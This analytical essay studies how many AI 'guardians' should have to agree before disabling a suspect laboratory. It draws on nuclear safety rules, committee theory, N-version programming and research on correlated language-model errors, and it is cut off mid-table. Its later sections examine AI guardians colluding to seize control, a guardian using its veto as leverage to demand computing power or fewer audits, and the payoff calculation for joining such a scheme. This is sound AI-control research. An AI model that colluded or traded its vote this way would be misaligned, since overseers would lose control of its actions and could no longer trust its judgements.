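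Refusing to act also has different consequences for a launch officer and an AI guardian. When deterrence has failed and the warheads have landed, an officer who won't turn the key does not add to the deaths at home and may spare millions of people abroad. His refusal might invite further attacks, but the harm that the weapons existed to prevent has already occurred. A guardian that wrongly refuses to act allows the harm it was meant to prevent.

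Launch on warning blurs this distinction. Under this policy, a state fires its missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. The National Security Archive (2019) notes that the Minuteman force remained on hair-trigger alert after the Cold War, and that Blair became the most persistent critic of launch on warning, partly because a fault in the warning system could cause an accidental launch. An officer or president in that position has much the same problem as the guardians, who must also decide quickly, on doubtful evidence, whether to take an irreversible action.

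Launching on warning would not stop the incoming warheads. It would mainly save the missiles from being destroyed in their silos, and a president who doubts the warning can leave retaliation to the submarines, which are much harder to destroy. Critics of launch on warning can therefore simply advise the president to wait. AI guardians, however, cannot protect anyone from an attack if they wait for it to happen before they act.

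Some planned nuclear uses come closer to protective action. Pakistan's battlefield weapons are meant to halt an Indian invasion already under way and so prevent defeat. A pre-emptive strike on an enemy's missiles would come closer still, because it would rest on a judgement about what the enemy was going to do. Sole authority is also hardest to defend for these uses. None of them has ever happened, so they add little to the safety record that the argument for several guardians relies on.

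Guardians might deter people as well. If everyone knew that the guardians could disable a laboratory within minutes, fewer people would plan a release in one, and the guardians would seldom have to act. Deterrence would not prevent an accident or stop someone who expects to die anyway.

### How often a group of guardians would err

Guardians can fail in two ways, so an agreement rule has to be judged by both. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied the same trade-off in firms. They compared two ways of choosing projects when assessors sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project must win approval at each level. In a polyarchy, several people can approve projects independently, so a project that one person rejects may still be approved by another. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects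 more good ones.

The hierarchy corresponds to a rule that all guardians must agree, and the polyarchy to a rule that any one guardian may act. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended the theory to committees and worked out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require. Under most agreement rules, guardians form a committee in this sense.

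Let *a* be the chance that a guardian wrongly approves action when there is no threat, and *b* the chance that it wrongly refuses when there is one. Assume for now that all guardians have the same error rates and err independently. Errors with a common cause would violate the assumption of independence. Under a rule that needs *k* approvals from *n* guardians, the group wrongly acts if at least *k* of them wrongly approve. It wrongly fails to act if at least *n* − *k* + 1 wrongly refuse, because fewer than *k* are then left to approve.

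If *N*(*j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* guardians out of *n*, the chance *W* of a wrongful action is the sum, for every *j* from *k* to *n*, of

*N*(*j*) × *a*ʲ × (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ʲ.

The chance *F* of a failure to act is the sum, for every *j* from *n* − *k* + 1 to *n*, of

*N*(*j*) × *b*ʲ × (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ.

In this example, each of three guardians has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving an action and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing one. These rates are invented, since there are no guardians to measure. If two must agree, a wrongful action needs at least two mistaken approvals. Each of the three possible pairs has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.000001, so the total is 0.000298, or about 0.03 per cent. If all three must agree, the group acts on a real threat only when none of them wrongly refuses. The chance of that is 0.95³,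 or 85.7 per cent, so the group fails to act the other 14.3 per cent of the time. The table gives the results for these and some other rules.

| Approvals needed | Wrongful action, if there is no threat | Failure to act, if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| One guardian alone | 1% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 0.0001% | 14.3% |
| Two of five | 0.1% | 0.003% |
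| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Four of five | 0.000005% | 2.3% |
| Five of five | 0.00000001% | 22.6% |

Compared with a single guardian, requiring three guardians to agree unanimously cuts wrongful actions by a factor of 10,000 but almost triples failures to act. Requiring two of three to agree reduces both errors compared with a single guardian. Requiring four of five reduces both compared with unanimity among three, so adding two guardians and allowing one dissent is better than requiring all three to agree. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on Sah and Stiglitz's theory, likewise found that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually not the best arrangement.

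The Minuteman rule requires two of five to agree, and with these error rates it strongly favours action. That suits crews carrying out an order somebody else has already approved, but it would suit guardians only if they were equally confident that action was warranted.

The table also shows how far guardians would be from meeting the standards for a warhead. Five guardians with these error rates would have to be unanimous to bring the chance of wrongful action below one in a billion, and they would then miss more than a fifth of real threats. The warhead's limit covers its whole lifetime, while the guardians' figure is for a single false suspicion, so their cumulative risk would reach that limit after ten false suspicions.

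### When unanimity is worth its price

Which rule is best depends on what each failure costs and how often each can arise. As before, let *p* be the probability that a suspicion is true and *C* the cost of the protective action. A wrongful action costs *C* and gains nothing. A failure to act costs *M*, the harm that the action would have prevented minus what it would have cost to take. The expected loss from each suspicion is then

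(1 − *p*) × *W* × *C* + *p* × *F* × *M*.

Moving from two of three to unanimity lowers *W* by 0.000297 and raises *F* by 0.135375. The second number is about 456 times the first, so unanimity is better only if

(1 − *p*) × *C* > 456 × *p* × *M*.

If true and false suspicions are equally common, a wrongful action has to do more than 456 times as much harm as a failure to act for unanimity to be the better rule. If only one suspicion in 100 is true, it has to do only about 4.6 times as much. Unanimity therefore makes more sense for guardians that investigate many false alarms than for guardians that hear only well-founded suspicions.

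The pathogen is a difficult case for unanimity. Suppose again that a release would do 100 times as much harm as the protective action, and that the action would prevent half of that harm. Failing to act on a true suspicion is then 49 times as bad as acting on a false one, and unanimity is better only if fewer than about one suspicion in 22,000 is true. If more than about one in 13 is true, the best rule would let any one guardian act alone.

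Few people would accept that last result, with good reason. An error rate of 1 per cent accounts only for honest mistakes, but the main reason for having several guardians is to protect against one that would disable laboratories for its own purposes. If one of three guardians always approved, the other two would still limit wrongful actions to 2 per cent under the two-of-three rule and to 0.01 per cent under unanimity. If one always refused, perhaps to use its veto as leverage, the two-of-three rule would fail to stop 9.8 per cent of real threats, and unanimity would stop none.

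If three of five guardians had to approve an action, one that always approved would raise the rate of wrongful actions to only 0.06 per cent, and one that always refused would raise the rate of failures to act to 1.4 per cent. A majority of five can therefore withstand one bad guardian of either kind much better than any rule for three guardians can.

If unanimity makes a group too hesitant, designers could also keep the rule and let each guardian approve on weaker evidence, relying on the others to catch its mistakes. Suppose this swapped each guardian's error rates, to 5 per cent for wrongly approving and 1 per cent for wrongly refusing. Unanimity would then produce a wrongful action 0.0125 per cent of the time and a failure to act 3 per cent of the time. Compared with requiring approval from two of the three original, stricter guardians, this would be better if a wrongful action were more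 than about 130 times worse than a failure to act, weighted by the odds, whereas unanimity among the original guardians required a ratio of 456. But each guardian might come to approve almost anything, assuming that another is checking.

### Graded and reversible action

So far the guardians have had only two options, to do nothing or to disable the laboratory and halt travel across the region. Much of the difficulty comes from deciding everything in one vote. Nuclear forces have intermediate steps. American commanders can raise the alert level through five stages, known as DEFCONs. At higher alert levels, missile units postpone training, speed up repairs and keep off-duty staff within reach of a telephone. Commanders can reverse all these measures, and none of them involves firing a missile.

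#### Different thresholds for different actions

One fix is to require more guardians to agree on some actions than on others. A single guardian might be allowed to request the laboratory's records or send an inspector, while two would have to agree to seal the building, and more than two would have to agree to close the region's airports.

The expected-loss formula supports requiring the most agreement for the most drastic step only under certain conditions. Drastic steps tend to go with grave threats, so *C* and *M* may rise together and leave the best threshold unchanged. The threshold should depend on how much harm a step would prevent beyond what milder steps have already prevented. In the pathogen example, the full action prevents 50 times as much harm as it causes. If sealing the building alone would prevent nine-tenths of that harm while causing almost none, halting travel would prevent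 only the remaining tenth, or five times the harm it causes. The case for letting one guardian order the halt then almost disappears, because more than half of all suspicions would have to be true to justify it, instead of one in 13.

A guardian could get round such a scheme by dividing a large action into small ones. Cutting the power, stopping the ventilation and cancelling the staff's passes might each fall under the lowest threshold, but together they would disable the laboratory. The rule would have to apply to the combined effect of everything a guardian had done within some period. Somebody would also have to classify each new action, and a guardian that could classify its own actions would in effect choose its own threshold.

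#### Reversible steps first

A temporary measure can give guardians time to find out more. Suppose that any one guardian may seal the building for an hour, and that two of the three must then agree before anything else happens. If the hour produced enough fresh evidence to make the later vote independent of the earlier one, the chance of wrongly taking the full protective action would fall from 0.03 per cent to 0.0009 per cent. Failures to act would rise only from 0.73 to 0.74 per cent. However, guardians would needlessly seal the building in about 3 per cent of false suspicions.

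That is a good trade if closing for an hour does little harm, but it is optimistic to assume that the two votes are independent. The same three guardians would vote both times, and one that misread the purchase records at noon might well misread them again at one o'clock. Waiting an hour helps mainly if it brings in a different kind of evidence, such as an inspector's report from inside the building.

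A reversible action can also do harm. Closing airports for even an hour could make a patient miss a transplant. If the suspicion is true, sealing a door may warn the culprit and prompt an early release. Nuclear alerts carry a comparable risk, because the enemy may take them for preparations to attack. In Pakistan's case, as Narang describes it, preparing the weapons for use would also loosen central control over them, so a seemingly cautious intermediate step would make unauthorised use more likely.

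Before a temporary measure reaches its deadline, people have to decide what happens if the guardians don't agree on whether to extend it. If a seal on a laboratory lapses unless the guardians renew it, a disagreement reopens a building that may be dangerous. If the seal stays until they lift it, a disagreement keeps a lawful laboratory shut indefinitely. Letting measures lapse seems better when they are burdensome and affect many people. Keeping them in place seems better when they impose little burden and address severe threats, as long as a human court or agency can end them.

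#### Easy to stop, hard to start

Another fix is to make protective action hard to start and easy to stop. Two or three guardians might have to agree before it began, and any one of them could halt it. This appeals to people who fear a runaway machine. The Minuteman arrangement is the reverse, since the other crews can override a crew that tries to block a launch.

If an action takes time, though, anyone who can stop it can veto it. Suppose two of three guardians can start to disable the laboratory, but the third can halt the work at any moment. The work will then finish only if all three accept it, so the group again needs unanimity. If each guardian halts the work whenever it would have refused, the chance of failing to act is again 14.3 per cent. Stopping halfway may also be worse than finishing or never starting, for instance if the guardians have turned off the air filters but not yet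 sealed the doors.

A limited right to stop would avoid most of this. One guardian could impose a single pause of, say, 20 minutes and state its reasons, after which two of the three could resume. Even if each guardian used its pause, the group would lose one of its six hours. This borrows the Minuteman override but first gives the dissenter time to be heard, which a launch crew doesn't need. Where stopping an action is plainly safe, as with a halt to flights, a lone guardian could have a stronger right to end it.

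#### Locking the laboratory instead

People could also change the default so that dangerous work needs permission, as using a nuclear weapon does. A laboratory's machines for making DNA, or its rooms for handling lethal viruses, could stay locked until several guardians had approved the experiment. If the guardians disagreed or lost contact, the machines would stay off and no pathogen could come from them. The agreement rule would then prevent an act, as it does for a warhead, and a failure to agree would delay research rather than allow a catastrophe.

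This repair seems to keep more of the nuclear precedent than the others, but it would work only where people know in advance which equipment is dangerous and can lock all of it. Because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons, a mistaken refusal would delay vaccines. The lock also wouldn't stop an unregistered laboratory or a pathogen that had already left the building, so guardians could stop some threats only by agreeing to act.

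## Shared errors among guardians built alike

The calculations so far assume that guardians err independently, so knowing that one is wrong does not change the chance that another is wrong too. Suppose A and B each wrongly approve action in 1 per cent of false suspicions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one false suspicion in 10,000. If B repeats half of A's mistakes, both will be wrong about one in 200, which is 50 times as often, although each guardian's own error rate is still 1 per cent.

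Keeping guardians apart does not make their errors independent. Two pupils who learned from the same faulty textbook will give the same wrong answer even in separate rooms.

### Two switches and two people

Warhead designers work hard for independence, which the Department of Defense lists as one of its four main principles of nuclear weapon safety. The two stronglinks in a warhead respond to different things. One opens when it receives the signal for human intent. The other opens when it receives a signal that usually comes from a sensor in the weapon, once the sensor has recognised the expected flight path, such as a ballistic missile's exit from the atmosphere and return. A thief who learned the first signal would still lack the second, because the weapon would not have flown, and a faulty flight sensor could not supply the signal for human intent.

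Engineers do not count on this independence where one cause can affect both stronglinks. A fierce fire heats both at once, so the weapon's safety then depends on its weaklinks.

The two-person rule relies on people for the same protection. The Department of Defense also screens candidates by reviewing their personnel files and qualifications. Officials repeat the evaluation periodically and whenever something casts doubt on a person's judgement. Screening makes each person less likely to err, but it does not by itself make two people's errors independent. Their errors are independent mostly because a grudge, a drinking problem or a lapse of attention usually affects one person at a time. Two officers who had learned the same procedure wrongly from the same instructor would not catch each other's mistakes in it.

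A single cause can also compromise two reliable people. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, describe a 2004 robbery at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves kidnapped two managers' families, and the managers then helped them take £26 million. No background check could have prevented this, because both managers were trustworthy.

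### When more guards give less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials and experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire. Redundancy means duplicating a part of a system so that another can do the job if one fails. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, sets out Sagan's three reasons for doubting that it always helps:

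- An added part can bring a common-mode failure, which Sagan defines as "a fault that causes all the components to fail". An aircraft with four engines is less likely to lose all its power than one with two, but more likely to have an engine fire that destroys the whole aircraft. With guards, the equivalent of the fire is an insider who helps the attackers.
- People may do less because they expect others to do the job, which Sagan calls social shirking.
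- People who feel safer may take greater risks, which he calls overcompensation.

Bunn and Sagan illustrate how people rely on one another with the case of Nidal Hasan, an American army major who shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in 2009. Two offices of a counterterrorism task force knew that he had been writing to a suspected terrorist. Each thought the other was monitoring the correspondence, and neither was.

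Nobody knows how strong these effects usually are. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supports Sagan on common-mode failure, but its results come from assumed relationships, not data on real guards. In the short mathematical model in *Redundancy and Reliability*, free-riding can make a system less reliable as redundancy increases. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. Sagan had illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75 per cent effective alone and loses 15 percentage points for each colleague added, so a force of six is completely ineffective. If each new colleague instead reduces a guard's effectiveness by 15 per cent of what remains, the force is much stronger than in Sagan's example and its effectiveness never falls to zero. Bunn adds that a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule, and that one traitor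 among 20 guards does less damage than one among five.

Carelessness alone would have to be extreme to cancel the benefit of unanimity. If three guardians each relaxed because of the others, but their errors stayed independent, each would have to wrongly approve about 21.5 per cent of false suspicions before the three together did worse than one careful guardian with an error rate of 1 per cent. Copying cancels the benefit much more easily. Ghaffarzadegan describes people in an unclear situation who decide that nothing is wrong because nobody else looks worried. If guardians B and C likewise approve whenever A does, the group is exactly as error-prone as A.

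### Copies of one model

The cheapest way to get three guardians would be to run one model three times. A language model uses a large set of fixed numbers, called weights, to turn an input into probabilities for each possible next piece of text. Copies have the same weights, so they compute the same probabilities from the same laboratory records. Their answers may still differ a little because the software usually picks each piece of text partly at random. Polling several copies can average out the resulting errors. But if the weights bias one copy towards judging an innocent purchase of DNA to be sinister, they bias every copy the same way.

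Duplicates work better in hardware because physical parts tend to wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that duplicating software does not bring the same benefit, because software faults come from the design, which every copy shares.

If three copies share all their errors, the error rates are the same as for a single guardian no matter how many copies must agree, so three approvals carry no more information than one. Copies would still protect against a broken machine or an intruder who had altered only one of them.

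Superficial variety does not help much. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety* gives the example of somebody afraid of oversleeping who plugs in several clock radios and sets some to buzz and others to play different stations. A power cut silences all of them. Three copies of a model with different instructions, such as one cautious and one sceptical, may differ just as superficially as the radios.

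### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers have long hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. Like the argument for several guardians, the argument for this method assumes that two programs are unlikely to make the same mistake, so an answer they agree on is probably right.

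*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program decided from simulated radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran every program on a million further tests and compared its output with that of a separate program they had good reason to trust.

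The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. Independent errors at the same individual failure rates would have produced fewer than 130 such tests on average. On two tests, eight programs failed.

In the published counts, the average program failed about 700 tests in a million. Across all possible groups of three, at least two programs failed together on about 37 tests in a million, compared with about one if their failures had been independent. A majority vote among three would therefore have failed far more often than the theory predicted, but still only about one-nineteenth as often as the average single program.

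Roughly half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the point where the angle is measured can be either between the other two or at one end. Contact between students does not explain this, since the shared faults found in the first analysis all appeared at both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes.

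Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. People or systems can therefore share errors even if nothing connects them. Suppose nine-tenths of false suspicions are so easy that no guardian misjudges them, and each guardian misjudges 10 per cent of the rest. Each guardian then has an overall error rate of 1 per cent, but all three wrongly approve in 0.1 × 0.1³, or one in 10,000 false suspicions, which is 100 times the rate for independent errors.

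They also suggest that testing removes the faults peculiar to one program and leaves those that many programs share. Developers of guardians would probably all test for the known ways such systems fail, so the faults that remained would tend to be ones nobody had thought to test for.

The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson do not claim that N-version programming never works. When supporters of the method attacked their conclusions, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argued that the critics had misdescribed the experiment. Knight and Leveson's central finding, that separately written versions of the program did not fail independently, is limited to the case they tested and is hard to dispute.

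### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards. Today's language models are much weaker than guardians would be.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
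| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose at random | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, average pair of models | 60% | 42% |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often still, but using models from different companies did not remove the effect. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

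More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy went with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for having the same developer. On Hugging Face, the shared developer mattered more, at 6.6 points. If the pattern continued, the most capable guardians might have the most similar blind spots, but that is a long extrapolation from exam questions.

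Multiple-choice questions are unlike the judgements guardians would have to make, but a third test used ratings instead. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. The models' ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

Mistakes in the benchmark could exaggerate all these results. If an answer key or a human's judgment of a résumé is wrong, models that get the right answer appear to share an error.

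The 60 per cent figure also applies only to questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the share of all errors that the models have in common. If guardians can only approve or refuse, two that are both wrong about a case must give the same answer. How often they are wrong about the same case therefore matters more, and the headline figures do not measure that. The figures still make it unreasonable to assume that guardians from different companies would err independently.

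Shared errors would also weaken the guardians' checks on one another. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, the graders systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. A guardian auditing another might likewise approve a misreading of the laboratory records if it had misread them the same way.

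### What a few shared errors do to unanimity

Suppose that a share *s* of each guardian's wrongful approvals are common to all the guardians, and that each guardian still wrongly approves action in a proportion *a* of false suspicions. All of them then err together with probability *s* × *a*. Otherwise each errs separately with probability

*d* = (*a* − *s* × *a*) ÷ (1 − *s* × *a*).

If all *n* guardians must agree, the chance of a wrongful action is

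*s* × *a* + (1 − *s* × *a*) × *d*ⁿ.

In the running example, *a* is 1 per cent. If the three guardians share a tenth of their errors, *s* × *a* is 0.001. Their separate errors add less than one in a million. The chance of a wrongful action therefore rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

Wrongful refusals work differently, because a single refusal is enough to block the action. Each guardian wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the time, and a tenth of these refusals are common to all three, so a common refusal has a probability of 0.005. When there is no common refusal, each guardian independently refuses with a probability of about 0.0452. All three therefore approve with probability 0.995 × 0.9548³, or 86.6 per cent. The group fails to act on 13.4 per cent of real threats, compared with 14.3 per cent if all errors are independent.

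| Approvals needed | Wrongful action, independent errors | Wrongful action, a tenth shared | Failure to act, independent errors | Failure to act, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guardian alone | 1% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Three of three | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 14.3% | 13.4% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Five of five | 0.00000001% | 0.1% | 22.6% | 21.1% |

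Shared errors remove most of unanimity's protection against wrongful action but barely reduce the number of extra real threats it causes guardians to miss. Three unanimous guardians are only 10 times less likely than a single guardian to take a wrongful action, instead of 10,000 times, and they still miss more than twice as many real threats. Adding guardians does not solve the problem, because the shared errors affect all of them. Five unanimous guardians, or 50, would wrongly act about once in every thousand false suspicions.

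If guardians shared only one error in 100, three that must all agree would take a wrongful action about 100 times as often as three whose errors were independent. For the chance of a wrongful action to fall below one in a billion, the limit for a warhead's premature detonation, the guardians could share no more than about one in ten million of their errors.

The model assumes that each error is either shared by all the guardians or independent. A real error might affect two of the three, which would hurt the two-of-three rule more than unanimity. The figure of one tenth is also an assumption.

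It would be extremely hard to show by testing that the share was small enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that separately written ordinary programs fail independently at the reliability levels life-critical systems need. To be 95 per cent confident that three guardians would wrongly agree on fewer than one false suspicion in a million, testers would need to present about three million realistic false suspicions without one such agreement.

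### Making guardians differ

#### Developers, data and tests

Hiring different developers is the obvious remedy, and the language-model results suggest that it helps somewhat, but it is expensive. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), producing N independent versions of a program costs roughly N times as much as producing one. Language models have revived interest in the method by making ordinary programs much cheaper to write, but versions written by the same model may share its mistakes. Hiring different developers for the guardians would require several organisations able to build one, and the third-best developer's guardian might make many more errors of its own.

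Different training data should help too, but the data can only differ so much. Developers who want a guardian to understand biology will all want the main textbooks, journals and databases in its training data, and an error in those sources could reach every guardian. Withholding some of these sources would make the guardians less alike by making some less knowledgeable. Developers also tend to adopt the training methods that work best. Kim and colleagues cite research that found similar internal representations across different models, which may help explain why their errors are similar.

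Developers could look for shared errors and design against them, instead of hoping that separate teams will produce diversity. Knight and Leveson note that hardware engineers already use special techniques to find failures that would affect several parts at once. They also gave each program a different set of acceptance tests, so that a single set would not filter the common faults in the same way. Guardians' developers could do the same and keep their tests secret from one another. The drawback would be that a developer who found a dangerous flaw might not tell the others, or that all of them would fix it with the same new training data.

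#### Sensors and evidence

Guardians could also look at different evidence. If A, B and C all read the same purchase records, a clerk's mistake could mislead all three, however different their training. Instead, A could read the supplier's records, B the laboratory's air sensors, and C the reports of inspectors. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that a rule counting independent sources of evidence did better than one counting votes. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, similarly argue, without measuring it, that AI supervisors can inherit the biases of the systems they watch, so oversight needs different signals and separate ways of observing.

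Separate evidence is harder to provide than separate models in some respects. It requires installing and maintaining extra sensors, and laboratories have to give several parties access to sensitive information. Each guardian would also have less information. A purchase that looks innocent and an air filter that seems to be down for maintenance might raise an alarm only if one guardian had information about both. Dividing the evidence could therefore make the guardians fail to act more often, especially if all three had to agree.

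As a compromise, each guardian could record a vote based on its own evidence before seeing the others' evidence or votes, and then discuss the case with them. This would require little beyond extra time. It would stop B and C from simply following A in the first round, and reviewers could later use the recorded votes to check whether the discussion had corrected an error or spread one. It would not help if all three had already made the same mistake.

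#### A check that isn't an AI

Another option is to require approval from something other than an AI system, such as a team of human inspectors with their own instruments. The inspectors could be worse judges than a guardian and still be more useful than a third guardian. Suppose they replace C, err twice as often in both directions, and share no errors with A and B, which still have a tenth of their errors in common.

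| Who must approve | Wrongful action | Failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.1% | 13.4% |
| A, B and the inspectors | 0.002% | 18.4% |
| The inspectors and either A or B | 0.04% | 10.6% |
| Any two of A, B and the inspectors | 0.14% | 1.6% |

Requiring approval from the inspectors and either A or B reduces both kinds of failure compared with requiring all three guardians to agree. But if any two of the three are enough, A and B can act without the inspectors, who then give no protection against errors that A and B share. An independent check therefore protects against shared errors only if the guardians cannot outvote it.

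Simple instruments could do part of this work. A pressure gauge can confirm that the laboratory's air is flowing outwards, and its reading does not depend on any language model's training, but it cannot be used to judge whether an employee's threat was serious.

Human inspectors can assess more than a gauge can measure, but they take time to arrive. A team that needs four hours to reach the laboratory uses up most of the six hours available. Keeping inspectors near every laboratory that might become dangerous would be expensive, and most of them would rarely have anything to do. Inspectors would also have to form their own view of the evidence. If they asked an AI system that had learned from the same sources as A and B to interpret their samples, it could make the same error they were there to catch, and they could repeat it in their report.

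## Collusion among copies and among different AIs

Suppose A, B and C all vote to disable the laboratory and halt travel. They may each have read the evidence correctly, which is honest agreement, or misread it in the same way, which is a shared error. They may also be colluding, which defeats the purpose of asking each of them separately. For example, they might be using the suspicion as a pretext to gain control of the laboratory's computers.

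The votes look the same in all three cases, but the guardians cast them for different reasons. An honest guardian votes on the evidence, whatever it expects the others to do. So do guardians that share a mistake, and they will change their votes if somebody shows them that the air filters were only down for maintenance. A colluding guardian votes yes because it expects the others to do the same, so better evidence won't stop it, and it will try to explain the maintenance record away.

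Colluders can coordinate without sending each other messages. Two petrol stations on the same road can keep prices high just by watching each other's signs.

### Acting, refusing and selling a vote

Guardians can collude to act when they shouldn't or to refuse when they should act. The table shows how many guardians would have to collude in each case under different rules.

| Approvals needed | Colluders needed to act | Guardians needed to block |
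|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| Three of three | 3 | 1 |
| Two of five | 2 | 4 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 |
| Five of five | 5 | 1 |

The number of guardians that must collude to act and the number that must collude to block always add up to one more than the total number of guardians. For a fixed total, a rule that makes collusion to act harder therefore makes collusion to block easier. Collusion to block may also be harder to detect, because a colluding guardian that refuses can appear cautious.

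When every guardian must agree, one guardian can block an action without colluding, and it can use that power to bargain. Guardian B may agree that the laboratory is dangerous but still withhold its approval until people give it something, such as more computing power or fewer audits.

The pathogen example shows roughly how much B could demand. The protective action costs *C* and prevents 50 times as much harm if the suspicion is true, so at probability *p* it is worth 50 × *p* × *C* − *C*. That comes to 1.5 *C* at a probability of 5 per cent, 24 *C* at 50 per cent and 49 *C* when the threat is certain. If people had no other way to stop the release, they would be better off granting B any concession that cost them less than this. B's bargaining power therefore grows as the threat becomes more certain and as the six hours run out, leaving less time to find another solution.

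Allowing one dissent removes most of this power. If two of three must agree, A and C can act without B, so B's vote matters only when exactly one of them refuses. If A and C each wrongly refuse in 5 per cent of real threats, independently of each other, B's vote matters in 9.5 per cent of them. Under unanimity, it matters whenever A and C both approve, which is 90.25 per cent of the time. To regain its bargaining power under the two-of-three rule, B would have to persuade C to refuse too, and C could still approve at any time.

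People could forbid guardians from attaching conditions to their votes, but the ban would be hard to enforce. B could say that it has doubts and needs permanent access to the airports' cameras to resolve them. To an observer, this would look much like a careful guardian asking for evidence.

### Why two officers rarely collude

Any officer who wanted to launch a missile without an order would have to recruit a partner, and recruiting is dangerous. The partner would probably be horrified and report the conversation. Several conditions make this likely:

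- The officers have separate interests. They have different families, careers and beliefs, and it is hard to think of anything both would gain from an unauthorised launch.
- Commanders can change who works with whom, so a plotter cannot count on keeping a sympathetic partner.
- Both would face severe punishment, and either could escape it by reporting the other.
- They spend limited time together, and afterwards each goes back to people who might notice that something was wrong.

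These conditions are not the only reason there have been no rogue launches. American missile crews also lack the codes they would need, so that record is weak evidence of how well pairing would work alone.

Most of these conditions don't hold for copies of one model. If the weights give one copy an aim that its makers did not intend, they probably give it to the others too, so replacing one copy with another changes nothing. The threat of being switched off may not deter a copy that cares mainly about what the remaining copies achieve. Limiting the time that copies spend together does little if each can predict the others by considering what it would do itself.

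Copies could still have conflicting interests. If each wanted to be the one in charge, they would be rivals even though their goals were worded identically. Whether copies would collude depends on whether their goals refer to themselves or to some state of the world that any of them could bring about.

Guardians from different developers are closer to the two officers than copies are. Their goals may differ, and replacing one with a model from another company is a real change. But they too might guess a partner's answer more easily than officers can, and a developer can't threaten them with prison.

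### The argument that capable AIs would collude

The argument has three premises:

1. The guardians want things that people would not approve of, and they either want the same things or can trade.
2. Each can predict well enough whether the others would join a scheme.
3. Each expects to gain more by joining than by keeping to the rules or reporting the others.

If all three are true, requiring several guardians to agree gives little protection, because the agreement will be available when they want it.

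The first premise is the easiest to doubt, since guardians that reliably want what people want have no reason to collude. But if people were sure of that, they would need only one guardian. Guardians with different goals could still make a deal. One that wants computers and one that wants electricity could split what they gain, though each would have to trust the other to keep the bargain afterwards. A deal is much harder if one guardian can succeed only when the other fails.

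The other two premises work together. Let *q* be the probability that enough others join, *G* the gain if the scheme succeeds, *P* the penalty if it fails, and *R* the reward for reporting it. A self-interested guardian joins if

*q* × *G* − (1 − *q*) × *P* > *R*,

which is the same as

*q* > (*P* + *R*) ÷ (*G* + *P*).

Suppose the penalty is 100, the reward for reporting is 5 and the gain is 10. Joining then makes sense only if the others are more than 95 per cent likely to join. A missile officer is in roughly this position. If the gain is 1,000 and the penalty is 10, a 1.5 per cent chance that the others will join is enough. A guardian that expected to end up beyond human control might see its choice that way.

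The number of guardians affects *q*. Suppose each guardian in a varied group is 90 per cent likely to be willing, independently of the rest, and the scheme needs all of them. A guardian that needs two partners has an 81 per cent chance of getting both, but the chance falls to 13.5 per cent if it needs 19. A willing copy can expect the other copies to be willing too, so its chance hardly falls as the number it needs grows.

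### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely self-interested superintelligence. In the formula, this means lowering *q* and *G* and raising *P* and *R*. He lists six conditions that help collusion and six opposite ones that disrupt it. The last column of the table applies these conditions to A, B and C.

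| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Three guardians |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Few |
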